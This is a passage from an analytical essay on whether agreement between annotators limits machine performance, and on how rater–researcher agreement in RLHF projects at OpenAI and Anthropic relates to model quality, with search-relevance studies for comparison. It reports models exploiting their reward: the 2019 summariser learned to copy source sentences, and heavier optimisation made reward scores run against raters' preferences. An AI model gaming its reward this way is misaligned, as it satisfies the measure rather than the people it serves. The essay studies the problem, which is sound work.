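The researchers' 73% agreement is not necessarily the most that any rater or model could achieve. People in machine learning often treat agreement between annotators as the limit on a system's performance, but Boguslav and Cohen challenged this claim in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, using biomedical text processing. According to Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems across six papers that scored higher than the agreement between annotators, yet lecturers and well-cited papers kept repeating the claim.

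Two judges drawn at random from a group match each other no more often than the group's majority answer matches a random judge. Suppose a share p of the group would choose A in a comparison between A and B. Two random judges both choose A with probability p² and both choose B with probability (1 − p)², so they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². The majority answer matches a random judge with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p. In terms of m, the two judges match with probability m² + (1 − m)². Since 1 − m is never larger than m, this is at most m·m + (1 − m)·m, which equals m. The two probabilities are equal only if the group is unanimous or evenly split.

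If 70% of researchers prefer A, for example, two researchers match 58% of the time, and a rater who chooses A matches a researcher 70% of the time. The rater scores higher without any special insight, because only the researcher's choice varies in that comparison.

The gap between the true ceiling and the agreement rate depends on how the disagreement is spread over the comparisons. If every comparison in the 2020 sample had split the researchers 84 to 16, they would have agreed 73% of the time and the majority answer would have scored 84%. If they had been unanimous on 46% of the comparisons and evenly split on the rest, they would have agreed the same 73% of the time, but the majority answer would have scored only 73%. All other patterns give a ceiling between 73% and the 84% from the two-option model. The real value was probably strictly between the two, since researchers at OpenAI agreed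 more on some kinds of comparison than on others.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how a developer can draw the wrong conclusion from this. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria, for judging long research reports. They recruited 16 experts, each with at least a master's degree, had three of them judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and used the majority vote as the reference. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. Scores from the best model's rubrics matched the majority vote 65.68% of the time. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels and conclude that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs rather than limited model capacity.

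The 71.4% is the agreement between two experts, but the rubric writer's score is its agreement with a majority vote of three. If every pair of reports were equally hard, each expert would give the considered judgment about 83% of the time, a majority of three would give it about 92% of the time, and a model that always gave it would score 92%. A fourth, equally good expert would match the vote about 78% of the time, beating the supposed upper bound of 71.4%. The limit would fall to 71.4% only if the experts were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. Agreement was higher for law and regulation than for the arts, so the limit is probably somewhat below 92%. But the rubric writer could be anywhere from 6 to 26 points short of it, and we can't tell from the agreement rate whether the model or the data is holding it back.

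In practice, systems can match a human reference more often than people agree with each other. In a test of persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed on the better argument 56.0% of the time, and a language model matched the majority of people 72.0% of the time. This does not show that the model is a better judge than a person, because a person would also find it easier to match a majority than to match one other person. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a similar result and warns that the two comparisons are not symmetric. *STATe-of-Thoughts* also includes a fairer test, which removes one person from the pool and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person does. The model did so in 84.1% of these comparisons.

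Essay marking shows the same effect on a scale with more than two values. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each mark as a true score plus a random error. Even a program that gave every essay its true score could correlate with the marks only up to the square root of their reliability, which is the share of the variation in marks that comes from true scores. The same relationship holds in the two-option model, where a perfect rater's chance-corrected score, 0.68, is the square root of the researchers' chance-corrected agreement, 0.46. Uto simulated two people marking essays from 0 to 10, with errors that had a standard deviation of 2 points. The two markers scored 0.68 against each other on quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure that penalises large misses more heavily, while the true scores got 0.89 against the average of the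 two marks. With noisier markers, these figures fell to 0.48 and 0.80, a wider gap.

### Why votes and reward models match researchers better

The same logic explains why groups of raters match researchers better than single raters do. If errors are independent, two raters out of three will usually outvote the one who errs. In 2020, OpenAI raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77% by taking the majority of three raters, and the two-option model nearly reproduces this rise. A single-rater rate of 72% implies an accuracy of about 0.83. A majority vote of three such raters would have an accuracy of about 0.92 and would match a researcher 78% of the time. The one-point gap between 78% and 77% could easily be sampling error, but it would also appear if raters sometimes made the same mistake, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters make.

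*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with three human coders who labelled the same texts. Using the majority label from the people raised agreement between people and models by 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, and using the majority label from the models raised it by 0.07. A developer can therefore raise its reported agreement by taking a majority vote among either its raters or its researchers, even if nobody's judgment has improved.

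A reward model also averages out individual errors, although it usually trains on only one choice per comparison. Richie and colleagues isolated this effect in a simulation in which two annotators sorted items into two classes using the same noisy rule. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, and a simple statistical model learned from the combined labels. The annotators and the model then sorted 100 new items. Over 100 runs, chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.16 between the two annotators and 0.35 between the model and the annotators.

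Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made them less noisy, and hid from the model a second piece of information that the annotators were using. The model still beat the annotators' agreement with each other under many of these conditions, but not when the hidden information was important enough. A reward model that cannot tell whether a summary is accurate also lacks important information. If it relies on length or style instead, averaging more choices will not make it judge as well as a careful reader. A reward model that has the important information may well agree with researchers more than the raters who trained it do, as Anthropic's largest reward model did by a small margin in 2022.

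### When judges make the same mistakes

Everything so far assumes that people make their mistakes independently. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) states a strict form of this assumption for people who code texts, under which each coder's mistakes must be independent of the others' and the text may influence the coding only through its true label. A fluent summary that leaves out the main point can easily break the second condition, because its fluency draws a researcher and a rater towards the same wrong answer.

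Shared errors can greatly increase the agreement rate. Suppose that two judges both choose the wrong output on 20% of comparisons, perhaps because both favour confident writing, and that each is independently right 90% of the time on the other 80%. They agree on all of the first group and 82% of the rest, or 86% overall, although each is right only 72% of the time. If their errors were independent, two judges with that accuracy would agree only 60% of the time. A developer who saw the 86% and applied the two-option model, which assumes independent errors, would estimate each judge's accuracy at 92%.

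*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) derives an upper and a lower limit on how often labels match an unobserved true answer, using weaker assumptions than full independence. If one judge being right doesn't make another less likely to be right, the average accuracy of a large group is at most the square root of the average agreement between its members. For OpenAI's researchers, that upper limit is √0.73, or about 85%. The lower limit on a rater's accuracy is the rater's agreement with the reference. It holds if, when the reference is wrong, the rater is at least as likely to be right as to give the same wrong answer.

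That last condition would turn the 77% into a guarantee, but it fails in exactly the cases a developer should worry about. In the example above, when one judge is wrong, the other is right only 26% of the time, and the 86% agreement is well above the 72% true accuracy. To find out whether the condition holds for real raters, someone would have to know which of the researchers' labels were wrong.

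Chang and Zhang (2026) prove in *Multi-Agent Screening* that if the truth affects judges' answers only through features they all see, those answers cannot distinguish a correct consensus from a wrong one, even with unlimited data and any number of judges. This is because one could change which answers are correct without changing the features, and every judge would answer exactly as before. The paper is about AI agents that screen documents for a human assessor, but the argument applies to any judges who rely on a common basis for judgment. If the shared features completely determine the judges' collective answer, its accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%.

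Some statistical methods, including a well-known one by Dawid and Skene, estimate each judge's error rate from the answers alone. Chang and Zhang explain that these methods measure errors against a hidden category that best accounts for the pattern of answers. Treating this category as the truth is an assumption that can't be tested with the answers. The two-option model is a simple relative of these methods, so its estimate of 0.84 for the researchers is their accuracy against whatever answer they tend towards as a group.

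When researchers share a mistake, labels that match theirs could still be close to what a developer wants, depending on why they share it, since their considered judgment is defined as what they would settle on after reflection. If two researchers both skim a post and miss the same detail, more time or an argument with a colleague might lead them to correct the mistake, and their labels then differ from their considered judgment. If they would defend the choice after any amount of reflection, the mistake is part of their considered judgment, and no comparison with researchers will reveal it.

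Shared error can be measured against a reference that the judges did not produce. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) scores ten language models against the preference labels in an existing test set. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.206, which is enough to reduce ten judges to the equivalent of about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Using different model families or prompts did not eliminate the correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an even lower equivalent number of independent judges for its own panel. Both results are about AI models, and there is no comparable measurement for the raters or researchers at OpenAI. People who learned a task from the same instructions and colleagues may share more or fewer mistakes than language models do.

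### Signs of a shared criterion in the 2019 figures

Ziegler and colleagues published all three agreement rates for each of two tasks, which is enough to check the independence assumption. Their raters chose among four options, so two people who are both wrong will not necessarily agree. If wrong choices fall evenly on the three other options, two researchers agree with probability

r² + (1 − r)²/3.

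On Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time, which gives r ≈ 0.77. They agreed with raters 38% of the time, which then gives c ≈ 0.44. Two raters with that accuracy and independent errors should agree about 30% of the time, but their reported agreement was 46%, with an error of two points. Sampling error in the 38% is unlikely to explain the gap, because raising the 38% by two standard errors increases the predicted agreement only to about 40%.

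The sentiment task is a useful contrast because the same company supplied and checked the raters. For that task, the model gives an accuracy of about 0.78 for researchers and 0.52 for raters, and it predicts 35% agreement between raters. Ziegler and colleagues reported 38%, again with an error of two points. The raters therefore behaved roughly like noisier versions of the researchers on sentiment, whereas on summaries they agreed with each other by using some criterion that the researchers did not share, such as a quick check for copied sentences.

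It would be safer not to rely on the even spread of wrong answers, or on every item being equally hard. A different calculation avoids both. For any one comparison, the chance that a random researcher matches a random rater depends only on what share of each group favours each option. Subtract the chance rate from each of the three agreement rates, then divide

(researcher–rater excess) by √(researcher–researcher excess × rater–rater excess).

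The ratio is 1 if the two groups lean towards the same options in the same proportions, and it cannot be higher apart from sampling error. Noise within each group largely cancels out. The ratio is about 0.5 for the 2019 Reddit summaries, about 0.9 for sentiment, and about 1 for the 2020 summaries, where all three rates were close to 73%. Each value has an error of roughly 0.2, so the sentiment result could mean anything from a fairly good match to a perfect one. However, the raters' idea of a good summary was clearly different from the researchers' in 2019 and indistinguishable from it in 2020.

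The published agreement figures are good evidence that OpenAI got its standard across to the raters in 2020, but I think they can't establish more than that. A developer can calculate the ratio whenever it has researcher–researcher and rater–rater rates on the same comparisons, which is a good reason to publish both. But the ratio could also be 1 if researchers and raters shared a blind spot.

### What hiring and coaching do to the figure

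The 2020 researchers had selected and coached raters to match their own choices, so the 77% is not independent support for those choices.

An entry test can reject the better rater. Suppose a researcher has a habit that gives the wrong answer on 20% of comparisons, and is right on 90% of the others. A candidate who always gives the considered judgment will match this researcher 72% of the time. A candidate with the same habit and the same accuracy elsewhere will match 86% of the time. With a pass mark of 75%, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the first candidate would usually fail and the second would usually pass. Coaching raters to choose as the researcher does will also teach them the habit.

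Luck affects the results of short tests more. The next table gives the probability that a candidate passes, calculated from the candidate's true agreement rate with the reference, assuming that every question is equally hard and independent of the others. The 30-question test has the length OpenAI used for its mathematics data in 2023 and a 75% pass mark, which requires 23 right answers. The 31-question test has the pass mark Meta used for Llama 2. The 100-question test is hypothetical.

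| True agreement rate | 23 of 30 | 27 of 31 | 75 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | under 1% | 2% |
| 80% | 76% | 23% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% | 81% | over 99% |

On the 30-question test, about one in eight weak candidates, with a true rate of 65%, passes, and about one in four good candidates, with a true rate of 80%, fails. If four weak candidates apply for every good one, about 39% of those who pass will be weak. Under Meta's higher pass mark, nearly all the weak candidates fail, but so do about a fifth of those who would agree 90% of the time. A 100-question test separates the groups much better, but candidates must do more than three times the work before being hired. Among people who pass any of these tests, the average score will overstate true agreement because some passed by luck. Later checks on fresh items, like those OpenAI ran in each round of its mathematics project, correct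 for this.

Small samples also make the headline figures imprecise. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures in language research, recommends reporting confidence intervals with agreement figures. A developer would need about 940 independent comparisons of each kind for a four-point gap, like the one between 73% and 77%, to be twice its standard error. The researcher–researcher figure from 2020 is based on just over 100.

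### More than one researcher per comparison

Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, propose having more researchers judge summaries that several raters have already labelled. A developer could then tell whether raters disagree with the research team or with only one member of it. Hagendorff and Fabi also want researchers to reach a minimum rate of agreement with each other before their labels serve as a baseline, but do not specify the rate. They think researchers "could also use some enhancement" before taking on this role.

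In the two-option model, a perfect rater scores 84% against one researcher with an accuracy of 0.84, about 93% against the majority of three such researchers, and about 97% against the majority of five. As the reference gets closer to the considered judgment, a disagreement is more likely to be the rater's mistake. But if the aim is only to rank raters and researchers' time is limited, labeling three times as many comparisons once each works better than labeling each one three times. Repeated labels are needed to estimate the researchers' own accuracy from the labels alone.

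Repeated labels help only if the researchers work separately. OpenAI's researchers reached 95% agreement after discussing comparisons, but Hagendorff and Fabi are wary of that figure. They cite psychological studies of groups, which find that people move towards one another out of a desire to conform, and that the agreed answer is not necessarily better than their earlier ones. One could test this by having researchers record their choices before the discussion, then asking others who took no part in it to judge the comparisons where someone changed their choice.

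The minimum rate has a similar weakness. A team can reach it by training its members on the same criteria until they make the same mistakes, and Hagendorff and Fabi recommend that experts receive the same training as raters. They also suggest recruiting new raters to judge the finished model, so that the people who shaped the reward model don't evaluate its results. The new raters would get the same training, so they could expose quirks of the original raters but probably not a mistake in the criteria.

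## Whether closer agreement with researchers produced better models

In OpenAI's 2019 summarisation project, raters often disagreed with researchers, and the model learned to copy from the source text. In its 2020 project, raters agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other, and the model wrote good summaries. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from closer agreement, because OpenAI changed much more than its raters between the two projects. When it left the raters with poorer agreement out of the 2020 training data, the reward model did not improve. Raters who judge by the wrong criterion can clearly spoil a model, but there is much less evidence that it helps to push agreement higher among raters who already understand the task.

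### A model that learned to copy

For the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues trained one model on 60,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and another on 60,000 comparisons of news summaries. Three raters then compared the trained model's summary with a competing one for each of 1,024 texts of each kind, using the same instructions as in training, and the majority decided. Raters preferred the trained model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles.

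Those scores were implausibly high for a small model of that time, and they worried the researchers. When they compared the summaries with the source texts, they found that the Reddit model copied whole sentences 71% of the time and the news model 98% of the time. The table shows how each alternative did against the trained model. The accuracy column gives the researchers' own counts of summaries in which the source supported every statement.

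| Summaries (Reddit / news) | How often they beat the trained model | Accurate, out of 30 | Whole sentences copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | – | 26 / 29 | 71% / 98% |
| Human-written | 4% / 16% | – | – |
| Starting model | 4% / 9% | 6 / 6 | – |
| Model that learned only from human-written summaries | 3% / 20% | 8 / 19 | – |
| That model after further training on comparisons | 20% / 26% | 11 / 20 | 6% / 30% |
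| First three sentences of the text | 55% / 60% | – | All |

Sentences copied from the source had an advantage because they are usually true. The written instructions were to mark down information that did not appear in the text, and they did not mention copying, so a rater who followed them exactly might well have favoured copies. But as Ziegler and colleagues point out, this does not explain why raters also preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Raters chose the first three sentences of a text over the human-written summary 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% of the time on news. The researchers concluded from these preferences that raters had judged the wrong thing.

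Evaluating a model with the raters who trained it, which the 2019 team warned against, can still catch errors that the reward model makes and the raters don't. The reward model imitates raters imperfectly, so a language model may find outputs that the reward model scores highly and the raters dislike. Stiennon and colleagues saw this in 2020 when they trained a series of models to optimize an early reward model's scores more and more strongly. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

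Comparing raters with researchers cannot expose an error that the researchers make themselves, and training makes such an error matter more. The 2019 starting model opened its summary with the first three words of the post on about 1% of Reddit posts, and the trained model did so on 28%. A preference for copied text can decide few comparisons at the start and most of them later, because training steers the model towards whatever raters reward.

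### What else changed in 2020

The 2020 results were much better. Raters preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to the Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger that had learned only from human-written summaries. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons reached about 70%, or about 65% after a correction for its longer summaries. Its summaries also overlapped with the posts slightly less than those of the model it started from.

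Raters from the same pool also judged these models, so the 2019 warning still applies. But this time researchers had judged some of the same comparisons, and they agreed with raters as often as raters agreed with each other. Whether or not the check improved training, it gave readers a reason to think that the researchers would also have preferred the new model's summaries.

The reason the summaries improved is less clear. The 2019 model had 774 million parameters and had first been trained to predict general text. In 2020 OpenAI used larger models that had already learned from human-written summaries. It also collected comparisons in batches, showed raters two summaries instead of four, and kept only posts whose human-written summaries fell within a narrow range of lengths. Any of these changes could have improved the summaries even if the raters had not changed.

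The 2019 results depended heavily on the starting model. When Ziegler and colleagues started from a model trained on human-written summaries and then trained it on comparisons, copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news, though the raters were no better. The raters preferred the copying model on 80% of Reddit posts. That may have been reasonable, since only 11 of the other model's 30 Reddit summaries were accurate. A researcher choosing between an accurate copy and a garbled paraphrase might also have taken the copy. A larger model that paraphrases accurately removes this dilemma, so the raters may have looked better because the models had improved.

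Ratings of summaries that no model wrote help separate changes in the raters from changes in the models. In 2019 raters almost always preferred the first three sentences of a Reddit post to the poster's own summary. In 2020 simple extracts like this did poorly with raters on Reddit posts. OpenAI had removed some bad human-written summaries in the meantime, which may account for part of the change, but its size suggests that better instructions and regular feedback changed what raters preferred.

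The change did not extend to news articles, where the researchers came to share the raters' preference for the opening sentences. In 20 comparisons where raters had preferred the opening by a wide margin, the human-written summary left out a key point 13 times and included information missing from the article 10 times. The 96% on Reddit is therefore better evidence of a rater mistake than the 84% on news.

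Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often people comparing two summaries from the same model chose the one that copied more. Researchers did so 62% of the time (±4 points) and raters 58% (±1 point). So by 2020, the raters no longer favoured copying more than the researchers did.

### Removing the raters who agreed least

The closest thing to a direct test of this check is an experiment on the 2020 training data. OpenAI found that neither leaving out raters with lower agreement rates nor dropping low-confidence labels helped the reward model. Stiennon and colleagues report this in a few lines without numbers, so readers cannot tell how many raters they removed or how large an improvement they could have missed.

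The data lost by removing raters may have cancelled out the benefit of cleaner labels. Judging by other figures from the project, that loss probably had a small effect. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, dropping a quarter of the data would lower it by less than half a point. If OpenAI dropped about that much and saw no gain, the cleaner labels also raised accuracy by less than half a point.

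A rough calculation shows why the benefit might be so small. Suppose that raters make mistakes independently and that the reward model in effect averages all their labels with equal weight. If *n* labels each carry a signal *s*, the strength of the evidence grows as *s*√*n*. Adding *k* labels with a weaker signal *t* changes it to

(*ns* + *kt*) / √(*n* + *k*).

For small *k*, this is an improvement whenever *t* is more than half of *s*. The chance-corrected agreement rate with researchers can be used as the signal, because the researchers' own errors reduce it by the same factor for every rater. The average rater's corrected rate in 2020 was 0.46, and half of that is 0.23, which corresponds to a raw rate of about 62%. Even the least proficient raters on the most difficult comparisons agreed with researchers about 65% of the time, so their labels should still have helped.

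The calculation fails if the weaker raters share a habit, because their mistakes then add up instead of cancelling out. Removing raters should help most in that situation, which probably arose in 2019. In 2020 OpenAI had probably dealt with it by screening and coaching raters before the experiment began, so the experiment compared only the raters who remained. It cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had included everyone.

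The labels used for scoring also make the result harder to interpret. OpenAI probably scored the filtering experiment on the same held-out labels it used to choose between reward models, and it had filtered those labels for likely agreement with researchers. If so, the researchers' standard had already influenced which reward model OpenAI picked, so filtering the training data could add less. But the held-out labels were the raters' own choices. If nearly all the raters shared a habit, a reward model that learned it would score well, and a filter that weakened it would seem to make the model worse. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered reward models on researchers' labels would have avoided this problem, but Stiennon and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

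They do report that the larger reward model, trained on all the labels, matched researchers on 78% of comparisons between summaries from a single model, the same rate as individual raters. But when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model only 63%. Checking raters more strictly would not necessarily remove a fault that arises when a model learns from their choices.

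### Training on easy and hard comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected comparisons instead of removing people as OpenAI's experiment did. They took the comparisons from 2020 that more than one person had judged and made four training sets of 2,000: one with the highest agreement between people who judged the same pair, one with the lowest, one with a mix of levels, and one random sample. Agreement among raters on a comparison reflects how close the two summaries are more than how well anyone matches a researcher.

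Gooding and Mansoor trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The mixed set gave the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set the least accurate. They then used the reward models to train a small summariser and scored its summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with human-written summaries. The same two sets ranked first and last. But ROUGE is a weak test of quality. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on summaries from their trained model, it matched raters' preferences only about half the time, which is no better than chance.

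The poor result for low agreement is unsurprising. In one of the 2020 comparisons, 22 people split 11 to 11, so a single label for that pair is effectively random. Comparisons with unanimous votes are more informative, but Gooding and Mansoor suspect that models learn superficial differences from them because one summary is so obviously worse.

Gooding and Mansoor's evidence that a mix beats uniformly high agreement is less convincing. They compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The mixed set did best on coherence and relevance but scored only 0.35 on factual consistency with the article, against 0.75 for the highest-agreement set and 0.69 for the random set. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the mixed and random sets had similar spreads of agreement, so the 0.34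 gap between them suggests that chance differences between small samples had a large effect on the results.

The study is still a warning against raising the agreement rate by choosing easier pairs, which might not improve the model at all.

Simulated movement is easier to score than summaries, which have no objective score, so experiments with summaries always depend on someone's judgment of the finished model. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) used three simulated tasks (standing, walking and running) to compare training on preferences from a crowd of people with training on those from a synthetic labeller, a program that stands in for people. The two sources did not need to agree strongly on the labels to produce similar performance. Human labels gave better results early in training, and synthetic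 labels gave better results by the end. Training only on examples with high agreement among annotators did not meaningfully improve performance.

A learner can probably reach a simple goal such as walking from many different sets of imperfect labels. That may not hold for a task such as summarising, where people disagree about the goal itself. But the study shows that low agreement between two sets of labels does not by itself mean that one of them will train a worse system.

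### Anthropic's models

Anthropic's first large project is the clearest case of low agreement (63% between researchers and raters) followed by apparent success. Raters clearly preferred the trained models to the ones Bai and colleagues started from. Raters also preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues advise treating this finding with caution. They note that they achieved their results "without sophisticated data quality controls".

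The judges came from the same pool of raters that had supplied the training data, the arrangement the 2019 team had warned about. In evaluations that did not depend on those raters, the two largest models improved on almost all of a set of standard question-answering tests, and the large models also did better on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model answers truthfully where people often hold false beliefs. Smaller models trained on the same kind of data got worse at the standard tests. These tests measure knowledge and truthfulness more than helpfulness, and the opposite results for small and large models make it hard to judge label quality from them.

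Anthropic also trained two models on about 44,000 comparisons each. The first learned from comparisons of an early model's replies. The second learned from an equal mix of those comparisons, comparisons of replies that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of replies from models that Anthropic retrained roughly every week. Raters clearly preferred the second model. Choosing better outputs to compare can therefore improve a model without stricter vetting of raters, although Bai and colleagues think their raters probably improved during the project too.

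Bai and colleagues considered using agreement to measure rater quality. Raters reviewed one another's conversations and said which replies they would have chosen. Those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, because it is harder to choose between two sophisticated replies. If Anthropic had dismissed people with low agreement scores, it might have lost those who asked the model the hardest questions. Bai and colleagues also tried scoring raters on how well they reviewed others' work, but these scores matched poorly with what the researchers saw when they read the conversations themselves.

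This evidence doesn't show that 63% agreement was good enough, because Anthropic did not train a second model on data from raters who agreed with its researchers more often. We don't know how much better such a model would have been.

### What outsiders found in Anthropic's data

Anthropic released its comparisons, and other developers have trained many models on them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, checked them against a committee of eight reward models that had scored well on a public benchmark. On 7.1% of the comparisons, all eight models preferred the reply the rater had rejected. On another 18.7%, only one to three models agreed with the rater. Together these make up just over a quarter of the data, with a higher share for harmlessness (39%) than for helpfulness (21%).

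A rater who disagrees with the committee is not necessarily wrong, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may not match what people really prefer. Anthropic's own researchers had disagreed with raters on about 37% of a small sample, so a figure of 26% is not surprising. Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the comparisons again. They found that the original rater had made a plain mistake in 64% of the cases where all eight models and at least two of the three people opposed the original label. In one comparison where all eight models opposed the label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a reply that suggested asking the dog to one that suggested a bed and some toys.

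Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that all eight models opposed and removed the harmlessness comparisons that had little support from the committee. They trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o compared the two models' replies to 100 prompts and judged the reply from the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good on 77% of them.

Cleaning the data seemed to help here, though it had not in 2020, perhaps because OpenAI had already screened its raters and Anthropic had not, so Anthropic's data had more plain mistakes to correct. But Yeh and colleagues had moved the labels towards the preferences of AI models and then used another AI model as the judge, so their result shows only that the cleaned data produced replies that AI judges rate higher. People might prefer those replies too, but the experiment had no human judges.

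Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found a problem in the harmlessness data that neither kind of cleaning addresses. They read about 4,200 conversations that raters had marked as the less harmful of two. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined a harmful request or explained why it was harmful. In 44.5% the model was harmless only because it had failed, for example by repeating the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and raters had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

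When neither reply was fit to imitate, the raters may still have chosen correctly between them. A researcher would probably have made the same choice, so the agreement rate could be high even for these pairs. Bai and colleagues had noticed the effect on their own models, which learned what to avoid but never saw a good answer to a harmful request. Yeh and colleagues also found many such pairs, and they recommend letting raters answer that both replies are bad. A developer could then leave those pairs out of training or write better replies for them.

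## Controlled studies of people who set a task and people who judge for them

When OpenAI and Anthropic compared raters with researchers, the researchers' labels were the best available record of what the developer wanted. Search engines are easier to study because the person who typed the query knows what they were looking for, so a hired judge who marks a web page as useful can be right or wrong about that person's need. Researchers who evaluate search engines were comparing hired judges with the people who set the queries long before RLHF, and their experiments show how closely one person can reproduce another's judgment. A smaller group of studies tests how consistent a person's own judgments are.

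### Judges who did not write the query

Engineers compare search engines on a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and labels recording which documents are relevant to each query. Many collections come from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations organised by NIST, the US standards institute.

In *Relevance assessment* (2008), Bailey, Craswell and colleagues had three groups label documents for the same queries. "Gold" judges had written the queries and were experts in the search task. "Silver" judges were experts who had not written the queries, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor query writers. The groups agreed little on which documents were relevant. The researchers then ranked the competing search systems by each group's labels to see whether the disagreements changed the ranking.

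The usual way to compare two rankings is Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and exactly opposite ones score −1. At a tau of 0.9, the two rankings disagree on 5% of the pairs.

*Assessors Agreement* (Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues, 2016) gives the tau values from this study and from earlier work by Voorhees, who had second assessors relabel documents for two TREC collections. It also reports a new experiment. The last column converts tau into the share of system pairs that swap order.

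| Study | Labels compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Query authors and other experts | 0.94–0.96 | 2–3% |
| | Query authors and non-experts | 0.66–0.73 | 14–17% |
| Voorhees | First and second assessors | 0.89–0.95 | 3–6% |
| Palotti and colleagues | Paid medical students, with some labels swapped | 0.90–0.96 | 2–5% |
| | Paid and unpaid medical students | 0.64–0.81 | 10–18% |
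| | Paid medical students and laypeople | 0.67–0.75 | 13–17% |
| | Paid medical students and random labels | 0.32–0.60 | 20–34% |

Experts could stand in for the people who wrote the queries with little effect on the ranking. Whether non-experts, called bronze judges, could do so is less clear, because the study's two published abstracts disagree. The version on Microsoft's site says bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts. The version in NIST's listing, *Relevance assessment* (Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues, 2008), says they may be able to, with some caution. Both abstracts say gold judges, who wrote the queries themselves, are preferred.

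In one of the earliest studies of this kind, Lesk and Salton found that only about a third of the documents that either of two judges called relevant were called relevant by both, yet the ranking of systems hardly changed. According to Palotti and colleagues, Lesk and Salton thought the ranking was stable because an evaluation averages over many queries and because judges disagreed mainly about borderline documents.

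This is less reassuring for a developer training a language model, because averaging does not remove errors that lean one way. Carterette and Soboroff deliberately added systematic errors to one TREC collection's labels and found that they could change the ranking of systems a lot. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) reports a relabelling of a popular TREC collection in which second judges often disagreed with the first but the ranking of systems stayed largely stable. Its hypothesis is that when a collection is reused for years, engineers who keep improving their systems against its fixed labels may end up fitting the opinions of the people who made them. The same thing happens much faster when a model is trained against a reward model.

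The experiment by Palotti and colleagues gives an example of systematic errors. People looked at pictures or videos of a medical condition and typed what they would search for, and paid medical students labelled the web pages that the search systems returned. Palotti and colleagues treated those labels as the standard and collected two more sets, one from unpaid medical students working in class under strict time limits and one from laypeople in the researchers' own laboratories. The unpaid students had much the same background as the paid ones, but they mostly judged whether a page matched the query, while the paid students judged whether it supported the right diagnosis. The condition behind a query about red marks on the legs after a trip was Rocky Mountain spotted fever, so a general page about rashes could match the query without supporting that diagnosis.

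On one measure of search quality, the unpaid students' labels gave a tau of 0.64 against the standard, compared with 0.60 for random labels. Palotti and colleagues suspect that the students, who already had the medical knowledge, needed training in the task. The high agreement among the paid students is weaker evidence than it looks. Only 13 of the 66 queries had two paid judges, so swapping one judge's labels for the other's left most of the collection unchanged.

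### Searchers with real needs

TREC assessors usually invent the needs behind their queries. Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, recruited 20 people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, and asked each for two searches they had recently done or were about to do. One had to be closed, with a single clear answer, such as the year a building was finished, and the other open, such as what led to the 2008 recession. Each person described the need behind each search in writing and said what would count as relevant. The researchers then chose eight of the 20 people at random. For each of the 16 searches these eight had supplied, the searcher and five others judged the same 15 documents.

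The others agreed with the searcher 79% of the time, 84% on closed searches and 75% on open ones. Corrected for chance, the overall figure is about 0.58, slightly above the 0.53 agreement among the five. Raters in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project agreed with researchers at about 0.5. The tasks differ, but a stranger working from a paragraph of description did about as well as a rater whom researchers had coached for months.

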